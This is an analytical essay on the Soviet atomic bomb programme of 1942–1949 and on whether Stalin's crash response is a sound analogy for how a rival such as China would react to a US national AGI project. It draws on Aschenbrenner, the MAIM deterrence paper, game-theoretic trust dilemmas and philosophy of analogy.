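# Where the Soviet atomic precedent fails as an analogy for AGI races

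## The Soviet atomic programme from 1942 to 1949

The Soviet Union began investigating an atomic bomb in September 1942 and tested one on 29 August 1949, four years after American bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Stalin turned a small research effort into an all-out one only after he had seen what the Americans could do. Critics of a government-led push to build AGI cite this as a warning that a rival might respond to an AGI project in the same way.

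AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that performs about as well as capable humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. A national AGI project would be a government-led, centrally funded effort to build it before rivals do. People often compare such a project to the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that produced the first atomic bombs. Compute is the computing power, supplied mainly by advanced chips, that developers use to train and run AI models.

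An atomic bomb works by fission. A neutron splits a heavy nucleus, which releases energy and more neutrons, and if enough of the right material sits close together, those neutrons split further nuclei in a runaway chain reaction. In the 1940s, a bomb could use either uranium-235 or plutonium-239. Uranium-235 makes up less than one per cent of natural uranium, and engineers have to separate it from the nearly identical uranium-238. Plutonium-239 hardly exists in nature. It forms inside a reactor, where ordinary uranium undergoes a slower, controlled chain reaction, and chemists then extract it from the irradiated metal. By either route, most of the work is in making the material, which requires factories.

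### A small wartime laboratory

Soviet physicists had followed research on uranium fission closely until the German invasion of June 1941 stopped their work. Most of them thought a practical use of atomic energy was fifteen or twenty years away. Georgy Flyorov, then in his late twenties, was one of the exceptions. According to Shamberg (2001), in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, he noticed that American, British and German physicists had stopped publishing on fission after the autumn of 1941, and concluded that the subject had become secret because somebody was building a weapon. He wrote to senior physicists, the Academy of Sciences and government officials, who mostly ignored him, and in mid-1942 he wrote to Stalin. Shamberg doubts that the letter decided anything by itself, because many spies' reports already pointed to the same conclusion.

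On 28 September 1942 Stalin signed a directive to find out whether a uranium bomb was possible. The historian David Holloway says in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that work began slowly, since the battle of Stalingrad was under way and everyone had other priorities. In February 1943 the State Defense Committee, which ran the Soviet war effort, put the programme on a permanent footing, and Igor Kurchatov, a 40-year-old physicist, became its scientific director. Kurchatov was reluctant because he doubted that a bomb could be ready in time for the war and wasn't sure that it made sense to try.

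His new institute in Moscow, Laboratory No. 2, had 74 employees at the end of April 1944. Shamberg counts 25 scientists among them, which is consistent with the figure of about twenty physicists in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Soviet Atomic Program* (2014). The accounts disagree about when Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, took political charge of the programme. The museum's short history gives the date as 1943, but the more detailed accounts by Holloway and Shamberg put Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, in charge first. Holloway dates Beria's takeover to the end of 1944 and Shamberg to August 1945.

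In September 1944 the laboratory started up a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, and used it to make the first micrograms of plutonium. Four days later Kurchatov (1944) wrote to Beria that the state of Soviet uranium work remained "completely unsatisfactory" compared with the colossal effort abroad. In May 1945 the two men asked Stalin for a modest expansion of some 400 more people for the laboratory, including support staff. Holloway estimates that the whole Soviet project employed about a thousand people in early 1945, perhaps fewer, which is roughly the size of the German project that never came close to building a bomb.

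### Hiroshima and the decree of 20 August 1945

In July 1945, when the Soviet, American and British leaders met at Potsdam to settle the aftermath of the war in Europe, President Truman told Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Accounts of Stalin's reply differ. Truman remembered Stalin saying he hoped the Americans would use it well against Japan, the British foreign secretary remembered him thanking Truman, and Stalin's interpreter remembered only a nod. Three members of the Soviet delegation later recalled Stalin saying in private that the Soviet project would have to speed up.

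Stalin had known about the American project for years through his spies, but he ordered a large-scale Soviet effort only after the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. The city's destruction convinced him to make a Soviet bomb the state's first priority, and on 20 August he signed a decree reorganising the programme.

The decree of the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) set up a Special Committee of nine, chaired by Beria. Its members included Georgii Malenkov, who ran the party apparatus, Nikolai Voznesenskii, who ran the state plan, and Boris Vannikov, whom Stalin released from running the munitions industry. Only two members, Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitsa, were leading physicists. The Committee was responsible for research, the search for uranium at home and in Eastern Europe, the factories, and the bomb itself. Under it, a new First Chief Directorate managed the institutes and plants,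 and a Technical Council with a majority of scientists vetted the plans.

Unlike an ordinary ministry, the Committee needed little approval from other bodies. Its orders bound other agencies, and it took matters that needed a government decision straight to Stalin. It set the Directorate's funding, workforce and supplies, which the state planners then had to enter in the budget under a closed heading, "Special Expenditures". No organisation or individual could interfere in the Directorate's work, or ask about it, without special permission. The decree's last point gave Beria control of all foreign intelligence on the subject. Five men received the full text of the decree, and others received only the points that concerned them. Kurchatov's name is not on the distribution list.

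The powers were about as wide in practice as on paper. In *Components of Success of the Soviet Atomic Bomb Project* (2020), the Russian historian Evgenii Artemov, who has worked through the project's published archive, counts more than a thousand government decrees on the project between September 1945 and August 1949. Stalin approved nearly all of them and cannot have studied many. When ministries objected, the Committee mentioned the objections in its covering note and asked him to sign anyway.

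In one case Artemov describes, the Directorate needed a site for another uranium-metal plant in September 1948 and chose a half-built car factory in Novosibirsk, on which the motor-industry ministry had already spent 60 million roubles. Nobody consulted the ministry, which was given a month to hand over the site and its buildings. Still, Artemov rejects the idea that the project went ahead regardless of cost. Beria, Malenkov and Voznesenskii were also responsible for the rest of the economy, and after Beria's arrest in 1953 one of his own deputies accused him of having been stingy with new construction.

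The Soviet Union had just lost 26 or 27 million people in the war when Stalin told Kurchatov, in January 1946, to work "on a Russian scale" and not to worry about expense. The project had become a crash programme, a state effort with top priority and near-unlimited resources to reach one technical goal as fast as possible. Fear also drove the project. In November 1945 Kapitsa complained to Stalin that Beria was like a conductor who waved the baton but couldn't read the score. Kapitsa was off the Committee by December and lost his institute the following August, but he stayed out of prison, which Shamberg considers rare luck.

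### From the first chain reaction to the test

Kurchatov had chosen plutonium as the main route to a bomb, with uranium enrichment as a parallel second route. He needed a reactor to make plutonium, and he had to show that a small one worked before he could build a large one. The experimental reactor, F-1, took about 45 tons of uranium and some 400 tons of graphite, which slows neutrons so that they split more nuclei. The graphite had to be so pure that the Moscow factory that made it replaced all its equipment. Most of the uranium came from stocks that Soviet search teams had found in defeated Germany.

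On 25 December 1946 Kurchatov started the F-1 reactor in Moscow and achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction on the European continent. Beria came to watch but was unimpressed, and wanted to know how he could be sure the reactor was running. Stalin ordered complete secrecy so that no foreign government would learn how far his physicists had come.

Kurchatov ordered the design of the production reactor, called "A", before F-1 ran, and work on it began in March 1946, nine months ahead of F-1's start. The reactor was built at a closed site in the Urals, code-named Chelyabinsk-40. About 45,000 people, most of them prisoners, worked on the construction there in 1947 and 1948, and Kurchatov and Vannikov lived close by for more than a year. The reactor started in June 1948 and reached its design power on the 22nd.

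The reactor then began to break down. After several stoppages, the engineers shut it for major repairs in January 1949 and restarted it at the end of March. Holloway, in his interview with the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, recalls that the closure lasted a year, but Shamberg's dates are more likely because the reactor had to produce the plutonium for a bomb in the only fourteen months between its start and the test.

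Extracting the plutonium required a separate, neighbouring plant, where workers dissolved the irradiated uranium in acid and recovered plutonium equal to about 0.01 per cent of its weight. Shamberg puts the plutonium in one bomb at about five kilograms, so one weapon required processing about 50 tons of uranium, and each ton took more than eleven tons of nitric acid. The plant delivered its first product in February 1949. In April the metallurgists had an 8.7-gram piece of plutonium metal, and by the start of August they had cast the two hemispheres for the bomb.

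In April 1946 the government set up a bureau to design the bomb, KB-11, at another closed site in the small town of Sarov, under the physicist Yulii Khariton. Its designers copied the American plutonium bomb, whose design a spy had passed on, because a proven design was the fastest and safest choice. They still missed the deadline of 1 September 1947 that a June 1946 decree had set for an experimental bomb. In February 1948 the government moved the deadline to March 1949, which they also missed. Enriching uranium took even longer. Beria gave the scientists at the uranium plant three months to fix their machines and hinted at prison camp if they failed, yet the Soviet Union had no highly enriched uranium for a bomb until 1951.

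The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb at seven in the morning on 29 August 1949, on a waterless plain in Kazakhstan about 170 kilometres west of Semipalatinsk. The bomb stood on a steel tower, and the army had placed houses, a railway bridge, 53 aircraft, 25 tanks and more than 1,500 animals around it to see how the blast would affect them. After the explosion, Beria embraced Kurchatov, then telephoned a physicist at another observation post who had watched an American test in 1946, to ask whether the two explosions had looked alike.

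He and Kurchatov reported to Stalin the next day that the explosion had equalled at least 10,000 tons of TNT. Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* gives a later estimate of about 22,000 tons. Stalin made no announcement, but within weeks an American weather plane off the Siberian coast picked up its radioactive traces. The test came two years later than Kurchatov had first scheduled. The US government had assumed that a usable Soviet weapon was about a decade away.

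The Soviet Union took several years after its first successful test to build an arsenal. KB-11 built the first production copies of the bomb in 1950 and stored them in pieces, and the country had around 150 warheads only by 1954.

### The size of the effort

The figures for the programme's workforce are better than those for its spending, and the best of them date from a year or two after the 1949 test. Holloway cites official numbers for 1951 that add up to more than 600,000 people: about 200,000 mining uranium in Eastern Europe, over 100,000 prospecting and mining at home, over 200,000 in construction, and about 100,000 in the weapons laboratory and the plants that made plutonium and enriched uranium. *Mobilisation and Competition in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Artemov 2019) divides the workforce of the early 1950s differently and gives figures that total 595,000: 145,000 on the staff of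 the atomic directorates, 190,000 in the East European mines and mills, and 260,000 in the construction arm of the interior ministry, who were a mixture of prisoners, military builders and hired workers, most of them ex-convicts. It is reassuring that the two totals are so close, though both may well come from the same records. Neither includes the staff of the outside factories that supplied equipment and materials, which Artemov thinks can't be counted from the surviving data.

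The figures for the years before the test are less complete. Holloway (2004), in *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, a review of a book by the Soviet nuclear engineer Arkadii Kruglov, puts the workforce of the late 1940s in the hundreds of thousands, including construction workers. Histories of the Manhattan Project usually put its peak workforce at about 130,000. The Soviet programme was therefore probably several times larger at its height. However, the 1951 count includes a huge mining operation for which the Americans had little need, and it dates from when the Soviet Union was already producing bombs in series.

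The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in the money of the time, a familiar figure repeated in *The insane costs of the first atomic bombs*, a popular article from We Are The Mighty. There is no comparably firm figure for the Soviet programme from 1945 to 1949. Builders could start work without approved designs or cost estimates, and the finance ministry was simply told how much to set aside. The plan for 1950 to 1954 is better documented. The government allotted 20 billion roubles for capital investment, raised that to 27 billion a year later, and then spent more. It did not calculate the running costs. Converting any of these sums into dollars would mean little, because the Soviet economy used state-set prices and prison labour. A better gauge of the burden is Artemov's estimate that in the early 1950s the two atomic directorates took up to 4 per cent of all capital investment by Soviet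 ministries and agencies.

The American and Soviet programmes took almost the same time to get from a first chain reaction to a first test. The Americans took a little over 31 months, from the Chicago reaction in December 1942 to the test in July 1945, and the Soviet Union took 32. The Soviet Union had a design that it knew would work, but it was a ruined country and still had to build most of the industry it needed.

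The Soviet response had five parts: the signal that made Stalin act, the knowledge his physicists could draw on, the organisation that commandeered whatever they needed, the materials (above all uranium), and the threshold the effort had to cross, which was detonating a bomb. An AGI race could match some of these parts and not others.

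## The argument from the precedent, and how to test it

### The case for a national AGI project

*IV. The Project*, an essay in Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, argues that the US government will take over the development of AGI and that it should. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, presents this mainly as a forecast. He expects the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily by 2027 or 2028, perhaps through defence contracts like Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's. He also expects Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site.

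Aschenbrenner worries most about theft. A trained model is a file of numbers, and anyone who copies the file has the model. He doubts that a private company could keep it from a determined Chinese intelligence service, and he considers this almost enough to settle the matter. His other reasons concern superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans in nearly all cognitive tasks, which he expects to follow soon after AGI. He does not want a chief executive in sole command of what would be the most powerful weapon in existence. He doubts that competing firms would slow down to solve safety problems. He thinks only a government could get far enough ahead of authoritarian states to give up some of its lead for caution, though he isn't confident that a government project would be competent. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) makes the security argument more bluntly, claiming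 that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory.

The idea gained official support in November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI in its *2024 Annual Report to Congress*. This was the first of the commission's 32 recommendations in importance, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The commission defined AGI as matching or beating humans in every cognitive domain, a somewhat higher bar than the usual one. Leading AI companies would receive long-term contracts and funding, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, so the commission, like Aschenbrenner, envisioned private firms doing the work with government money. In February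 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, made the same comparison, calling the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", as Gibbons notes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026).

Aschenbrenner follows the American side of the atomic story closely. Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, the government gave the physicist Enrico Fermi $6,000 after months of delay, and the full-scale effort began only in December 1941. He concludes that governments start late and then move very fast. He leaves out the Soviet government, which did the same. He expects China to launch a formidable AGI effort, but he treats it as something that will happen whatever Washington does. He would try to discourage it by offering a share of the peaceful benefits to countries that give up their own superintelligence projects, much as President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme offered civilian nuclear technology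 in the 1950s.

The argument depends heavily on whether he is right that the rival will race anyway. If he is, an American project provokes nothing, and staying out only means losing. However, governments can misjudge this badly. The United States built its bomb partly out of fear of a German one, but according to a 2022 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Hitler had decided against a sprint in June 1942, after his experts told him a bomb would take three to four years.

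### Two versions of the reply

Critics reply that the project would itself cause the race. They expect an action-reaction pattern, in which one state's weapons effort causes a rival to begin or speed up its own. Two papers contain careful versions of this argument, with different predictions about how the rival would react.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the rival to wreck the project. They argue that a state close to superintelligence endangers every other state. If it loses control of the system, everyone may suffer. If it keeps control, it may gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to overcome a rival's defences, including its nuclear deterrent. A rival that sees either outcome coming has a strong reason to stop the project while it still can. It could covertly corrupt a training run or, at the extreme, attack the data centres.

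Because both sides can do this, the three authors think neither will dare to make an open bid for superintelligence. They call the condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, when neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. They think the world is already drifting towards MAIM and that governments should strengthen it. They want each side to tell the other in advance how it would escalate, build its data centres far from cities, and let the other see some of what happens inside them.

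Hendrycks put the case against a national project more briefly in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (2025), a post accompanying the paper. He argued that the project's data centres would be easy to find and hit. Many researchers at American laboratories have family in rival countries, and many others would fail a security clearance. Guarding the project's secrets against a superpower would take so much time and money that the project would slow down. In an interview with Lawfare, he added that neither country can now assume it would have a substantial lead.

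Readers of the post raised doubts about the deterrence half of this, some of them serious. A state that fires nuclear missiles knows that it will get missiles back, because nobody can destroy every submarine, but a state that attacks data centres can be much less sure of the outcome. One reader pointed out that cyberattacks seldom disable anything for more than days or weeks, and that the United States has dozens of large data-centre campuses. Another expected any state that took the threat seriously to bury its computers and disconnect them from the internet. Outsiders might also be unable to tell whether a hidden cluster was years behind or close to a breakthrough.

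*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) states that a regime of threatened sabotage is stable only if each side can see and damage the other's projects. Its historical precedents are the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, the Allied sabotage of Germany's during the war, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. None of these involved two great powers with nuclear weapons, and North Korea got its bomb anyway. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points to a further weakness. Mutual deterrence would slow both sides down, which the paper supports, but if better surveillance and security made covert sabotage impossible, each side would be left threatening the other's data centres with missiles.

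MAIM is a theory of why a rival would attack. One reader objected that if the Chinese company DeepSeek can nearly match OpenAI with fewer resources, the Chinese government would do better to give DeepSeek more resources than to risk a war by attacking OpenAI. Stalin made roughly that choice in 1945, and the Soviet Union spied and built its own bomb rather than attack.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, allow for both reactions. They take two assumptions from the people who want to race and ask what follows, without trying to show that superintelligence is near or that it would decide wars. One assumption is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive advantage over the rest, which they think would require a sudden leap in capability. The other is that states are rational, care above all about their own survival, and understand what superintelligence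 would mean.

On these assumptions, they argue, a race endangers even the state that wins it. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack before that happens, perhaps with a strike it hopes will stay limited. A system able to overpower any army would be a mortal danger to its makers if they lost control of it, and rushing makes losing control more likely. If they kept control, the few people in charge would have the same overwhelming power over their fellow citizens, so an American victory might end democracy in the United States.

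Katzke and Futerman consider three ways in which the United States might race without provoking an attack. Its rivals might not have noticed how important superintelligence is, but then there is nobody to race against. The United States might keep the project secret, but the construction, power use and supply chains would reveal it. Or a rival might hold back because it believed it could win, but then the race would be close, with no time to spare for safety. Only this last case resembles what the Soviet Union did. If the rival can steal the research, the American lead disappears, and if it can't, it has more reason to use force.

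They then ask whether states could agree not to race, and answer with a small piece of game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and both end up worse off. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is a trust dilemma, where each player would rather cooperate as long as the other does too. The table gives one state's payoffs in their example. (They print the two unequal outcomes in the opposite of the usual order.)

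| | The rival refrains | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **The state refrains** | 10 | 0 |
| **The state races** | 2 | 1 |

Suppose the state thinks the rival will refrain with probability *p*. The state's expected payoff is then 10*p* if it refrains and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, if it races. Refraining is better when 10*p* is more than 1 + *p*, which means *p* must be above 1/9, or about 11 per cent. Because the state needs so little confidence in its rival with these payoffs, Katzke and Futerman think that imperfect inspections could be enough.

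But the payoffs are invented, and the result depends on them. Another example in the same paper reaches the opposite conclusion. Suppose Washington sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America does not, an outcome it considers equally bad. A government that puts survival first will then build. An agreement would change its decision only by cutting the 20 per cent risk to below 10 per cent. The example leaves out the risk that building starts a war, which would count against building. The real disagreement with Aschenbrenner is over the bottom left corner of the table. He thinks a democracy that built superintelligence first and alone could use its lead to make the world safe. Anyone who gives that outcome a payoff above 10 is back in a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of inspection changes what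 each side would prefer to do.

Neither paper bases an argument on the Soviet bomb. Hendrycks and colleagues draw on nuclear history more broadly, mostly Cold War deterrence and later efforts to stop the spread of weapons. They mention the Soviet Union only in passing and don't mention its crash programme. Katzke and Futerman mention the Soviet Union twice, once for spying on the Manhattan Project and once for a 1990 joint statement with the United States on strategic stability. Anyone who wants to use the Soviet response as a warning has to make that argument themselves.

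### The argument from the Soviet bomb

A fair version goes like this:

1. The United States built an atomic bomb in a secret state project, and in August 1945 it showed the world what the bomb could do.
2. The Soviet government responded with a crash programme that it would not otherwise have begun at that time or on that scale.
3. The programme ended the American monopoly within four years.
4. A national AGI project would resemble the American atomic effort in whatever made the Soviet government respond, and today's likeliest rival, China, resembles the Soviet Union in whatever made its response succeed.
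5. Therefore a national AGI project would probably lead China to begin a crash programme of its own, and China would probably catch up within a few years.

Premises 1 and 3 are a matter of record. Premise 2 is harder to establish because it is a claim about what would have happened otherwise. The timing supports it, since Stalin signed the decree two weeks after Hiroshima. But Soviet physicists had been working on a bomb since 1942, and a victorious Soviet Union might well have built one eventually whatever the Americans did. It is safer to conclude only that Hiroshima determined the speed and scale of the Soviet program.

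Premise 4 draws the analogy by making two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that the American project would give China a motive like Stalin's. The second is that China could get the means it needed, as Stalin did. The signal bears on motive, while knowledge, organisation and materials are means. The threshold bears on both, because a working bomb gave the Soviet leadership a goal and later showed that the programme had succeeded. The conclusion could therefore be wrong in two ways. China might start a crash programme and fail, or it might be able to catch up but never see the need for a crash programme.

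Even if the conclusion is true, it does not follow that the United States should stay out of the race. Someone could accept every step of the argument and still think a lead of a few years is worth having, as American leaders did in 1945. The argument gives a reason against the project, but the strength of that reason depends on what the leader can do with the lead and how the race affects both sides' safety.

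### Which differences count

Most differences between AGI and the atomic bomb don't show that the analogy fails. For example, software isn't radioactive like uranium, but that doesn't settle what China would do.

*Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), by the British philosopher Mary Hesse, gives a standard account of how to tell which differences between two cases matter. Hesse set out an analogy as two columns, one for each case. Her best-known example pairs sound with light: echoes with reflections, loudness with brightness, pitch with colour. The similarities run across the columns, and the connections within a single case run down its column, such as the link between an echo and whatever produces it. Hesse argued that the similarities support a conclusion only when the connections down the column are causal and the features that do the causing are not among the known differences between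 the two cases.

The philosopher Paul Bartha developed the idea in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010). He says the arguer must state the connection between the premises and the outcome in the original case, which he calls the prior association. There must also be reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case, with no critical difference to prevent it.

A difference between the bomb and AGI, however striking, counts against the argument from the Soviet precedent only if it removes or weakens something that caused the Soviet outcome, or adds an obstacle that Stalin did not face.

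The difference that critics mention most often, that AI is useful for almost everything while the bomb was only a weapon, barely matters to motive. Stalin wanted a bomb because the Americans had one. If China's leaders came to believe that an American AGI threatened them, its civilian uses would hardly reassure them. If anything, those uses would give them a second reason to build their own.

The critics seldom mention that the American bomb already existed when Stalin signed his decree. It was too late to sabotage the project or negotiate it away, and a threat to bomb Los Alamos would have been absurd. If he wanted to end the American monopoly, he had to build a bomb himself. A rival that learned of a national AGI project three years before it was due to finish could also build its own, but it could instead steal, sabotage, threaten or bargain, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect it to do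 some of these first. Stalin built a bomb partly because he had no alternative, so this difference passes the test and weakens the inference that a rival would start a crash programme. It doesn't show that an AGI project would be safe, because a rival that attacks data centres may well be worse than one that builds its own AGI.

A difference between the Soviet atomic project and an AGI race can matter for one half of the conclusion but not the other. For example, whether a country can buy advanced chips strongly affects whether its leaders get AGI, but has little effect on whether they want it.

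### Whether the nuclear comparison misleads

Some critics, including Kahn and Horowitz (2025), would like to drop the comparison altogether. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* gives three reasons. First, AI is a general-purpose technology, whereas nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy and nuclear technology matters politically mainly as a weapon. Second, AI has no input like enriched uranium or plutonium that a group of suppliers can withhold, because chips are smuggled, Chinese firms will probably learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the need for them. Third, the value of AI rises gradually with its performance, while a state either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't.

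They argue against governing AI through something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. They see the existing controls on nuclear technology as an export cartel, and a cartel needs something that only its members can supply. All three reasons count against that idea, but they affect the warning drawn from the Soviet bomb differently. As noted above, the generality of AI hardly affects China's motive. The lack of a scarce input strengthens the warning, because a rival that nobody can shut out will catch up. Only the point about degrees could seriously weaken the warning, since it might mean that there is never a moment like Hiroshima to react to.

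A similar point applies to a contrast drawn in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). Intelligence agencies can watch reactors and centrifuges move across borders, but hardly anything can stop a model from spreading once its developer has released it openly. This makes it harder to control AI the way governments control nuclear material, and it adds to the worry that a rival will catch up.

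Rebecca Gibbons, writing in September 2026, thinks nuclear analogies are misdirecting American policy. She objects to how they treat command, safety and the Manhattan Project. She finds the comparison of command partly useful, since an American president can order a nuclear launch alone and the heads of a few AI companies can likewise decide alone to release systems that might harm millions. But a missile does its damage within half an hour of the order, while a released model causes harm later, when other people use it for their own purposes. Gibbons is right that this difference matters for safeguards, though it has much less to do with how a foreign government would react to a state project.

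The historian Adam Tooze argues more broadly in *Against historic normalization* (2026) that people turn to history when they are uncertain and tend to pick stories that end well. The nuclear arms race is comforting because the world survived it and the West won the Cold War. He adds, in a column for Caixin, that AI, unlike the bomb, comes from private firms. The charge of false comfort fits officials who invoke the Manhattan Project to inspire people better than it fits those who cite the Soviet precedent to alarm their readers. But the second group also knows how the first arms race ended, and it would be easy to assume that another would end the same way.

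The best defence of the comparison comes from Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University. Her review, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), covers 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She sorted them by the problem they address: the early development of a powerful technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. The works list most of the differences that critics bring up, including the speed of AI progress, the role of private companies and the difficulty of checking what software does. Hatz's central finding is that the works use the comparison in ways that don't require the two technologies to be much alike.

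Some writers borrow concepts from nuclear history, as Hendrycks and colleagues did with mutual assured destruction. Others use the history to make bold proposals respectable, since serious people in the 1940s wanted to put all dangerous atomic work under international control. Still others draw cautionary lessons from it. For this last use, Hatz thinks differences between the technologies can even help, because it is useful to know when they would make a policy that worked for nuclear weapons fail for AI.

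Hatz has a good case, with a reservation about how she chose her 43 works. She left out works that discuss the analogy without studying a nuclear case in depth, and works that make no recommendations. This is a sensible way to find lessons, but it means that most of the works come from people who already thought the comparison worth making. They can show how researchers use the analogy, but not that it has led them to the right answers.

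The other reservation is that cautionary lessons come in two kinds. The lesson that inspections worked for reactors but may not work for software depends on a difference, as Hatz says. But "this went badly in 1945, so it will go badly again" depends on a similarity, because it assumes that the same causes are still at work. The argument from the Soviet bomb is of this second kind, a forecast even though it sounds like a warning. Hatz's general defence of the nuclear comparison therefore does not cover it, and it has to pass the stricter test that Hesse and Bartha describe.

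Her review contains no precedent for doing this with the Soviet programme. The works she summarises describe the Soviet Union as a thief of atomic secrets, the government that rejected international control, a rival in an arms race and an occasional partner on nuclear safety, but they do not discuss the four-year programme that produced its bomb.

Hatz also reports a problem that no choice of method will remove, which is that there is only one case to learn from. Zaidi and Dafoe stress this, and the philosopher Toby Ord points out in one of the works she reviews that history can't be rerun without Hiroshima. We can't estimate from one case how often a great power answers a rival's breakthrough with a crash programme, but we can study in detail how one great power came to do so, because the decrees, the letters to Stalin and the memories of the people around him survive.

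## What set off the Soviet response, and whether AI has an equivalent

### Why Soviet leaders waited

Soviet intelligence had good evidence that an atomic bomb was feasible almost four years before Hiroshima. In July 1941 the MAUD Committee, six physicists advising the British government, concluded that about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would make a bomb and that Britain could have one within a few years. John Cairncross, a Soviet agent in London, obtained the report, and it reached Moscow that October, but nobody there acted on it. Holloway gave two reasons in his interview with the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. The first was that the German army was advancing on Moscow, so a weapon that might exist in three years was nobody's priority. The second was that Beria, who controlled the spies, suspected a trap because the material from Cairncross and the other Cambridge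 graduates spying for him was so good.

The Germans eventually retreated, but Beria's distrust lasted. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an account of Holloway's book, quotes a KGB officer on Beria's theory that the enemy wanted to lure the Soviet Union into enormous spending on "work which had no future". The theory made some sense, since such a trick would have been effective against a country short of everything. Further reports couldn't refute it, because an enemy running the trick would keep sending them. Kurchatov read the MAUD report in late 1942 and told the government that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought, but he couldn't prove it without building one.

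By July 1945 the intelligence was detailed. A report to Beria said the Americans would test a plutonium bomb on 10 July and predicted an explosion equal to 5,000 tons of TNT. The test took place on 16 July, and the explosion was about four times as powerful as predicted. According to Carnegie Quarterly, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for the Soviet Union, had also reported that the Americans meant to use the bomb on Japan if the test succeeded. Holloway said in 2018 that he had seen no document showing that Soviet leaders knew this. Stalin's behaviour suggests that he wasn't expecting the Americans to use the bomb on Japan. He had planned to attack the Japanese on 10 August, and after Hiroshima he brought the attack forward by 48 hours because he feared the war would end before he could take the territory the Allies had promised him.

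Intelligence about British and German atomic work helped persuade Stalin to sign the directive of September 1942, but the directive led only to a small laboratory. He ordered the crash programme in response to the Americans dropping a bomb on a city. This weakens the Soviet response as a warning against a national AGI project, because Stalin had known about the American project for years and had only hedged against it.

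Stalin may have begun to react at Potsdam, two weeks before Hiroshima, when he learned of the successful American test. Three Soviet delegates remembered him talking there about speeding up the work. A 1995 review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books mentions a fourth witness, a very junior official at the time, who claimed to have overheard Stalin sending an order to accelerate it. The reviewer gives this claim little weight because the man's book is full of errors. Even if all four witnesses were right, Stalin was reacting to a bomb that had already been shown to work.

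Stalin was afraid that Washington would use its atomic monopoly to dictate the postwar settlement. He did not think an American attack was imminent, since he expected the next great war in twenty or thirty years and the United States had only nine atomic weapons in 1946 and thirteen in 1947. His fear of American pressure depended on other governments having seen what the bomb could do, because they would not make concessions if they doubted that it worked.

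### Would the Soviet Union have built a bomb anyway?

If the United States had built a bomb and never used it, the Soviet Union would almost certainly still have wanted one. Holloway thinks Stalin would have wanted one even if Truman had kept him fully informed, because he objected more to the American monopoly than to the bomb itself. The programme might have started later or grown more slowly, but a successful test and a spy's description of it would have been hard to ignore for long.

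It is harder to say what would have happened without an American bomb. The Soviet laboratory was growing before Hiroshima, and by May 1945 a Soviet team was searching Germany for uranium. After the war Stalin also spent heavily on rockets, radar and jet engines to prepare for a war he thought was decades away, so he would probably have backed atomic weapons eventually. But his country was in ruins, he saw no immediate military threat, and his police chief suspected that the whole idea was a trap.

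Carnegie Quarterly gives 1951 or 1952, the date usually cited, as the best estimate of when the Soviet Union could have had a bomb without intelligence about the American one. That estimate still assumes that Hiroshima happened and led Stalin to spend whatever was necessary. The crash programme took four years, so without Hiroshima a bomb would have arrived at least four years after whatever date he made that decision. If he had waited until his physicists had a reactor running, which at the laboratory's own pace might have been the late 1940s, the first test would have come in the early or middle 1950s. This is guesswork, but it suggests that Hiroshima brought the Soviet bomb forward by several years rather than by decades.

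A similar limit applies to AI. Chinese companies are already building advanced models, so an American project could at most change how fast they move and how much their government helps them.

### Five AI events compared with Hiroshima

Hiroshima was a demonstration event, a single public event that proves to rivals that a technology works and shows them what it can do. Four of its features mattered to Stalin.

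The bombing of Hiroshima was public, so Beria could no longer suspect a forgery, and every other government knew what Stalin knew. It showed unmistakably that an atomic bomb would work. As a military event, it bore directly on the balance of power. And the bomb came from a single government programme, so Stalin knew whom he had to catch up with and roughly what he had to copy.

The table compares five AI events with Hiroshima on the same features.

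| Event | Public | Unmistakable | Military | From one programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, 1945 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, a government's |
| AlphaGo, 2016 | Yes | Yes, for one game | No | One company |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | Yes | Partly | No | One company, soon with imitators |
| DeepSeek R1, 2025 | Yes | Partly | No | One company, and a Chinese one |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The announcement only | Partly | Largely | One company |
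| Mathematics results, October 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | One company |

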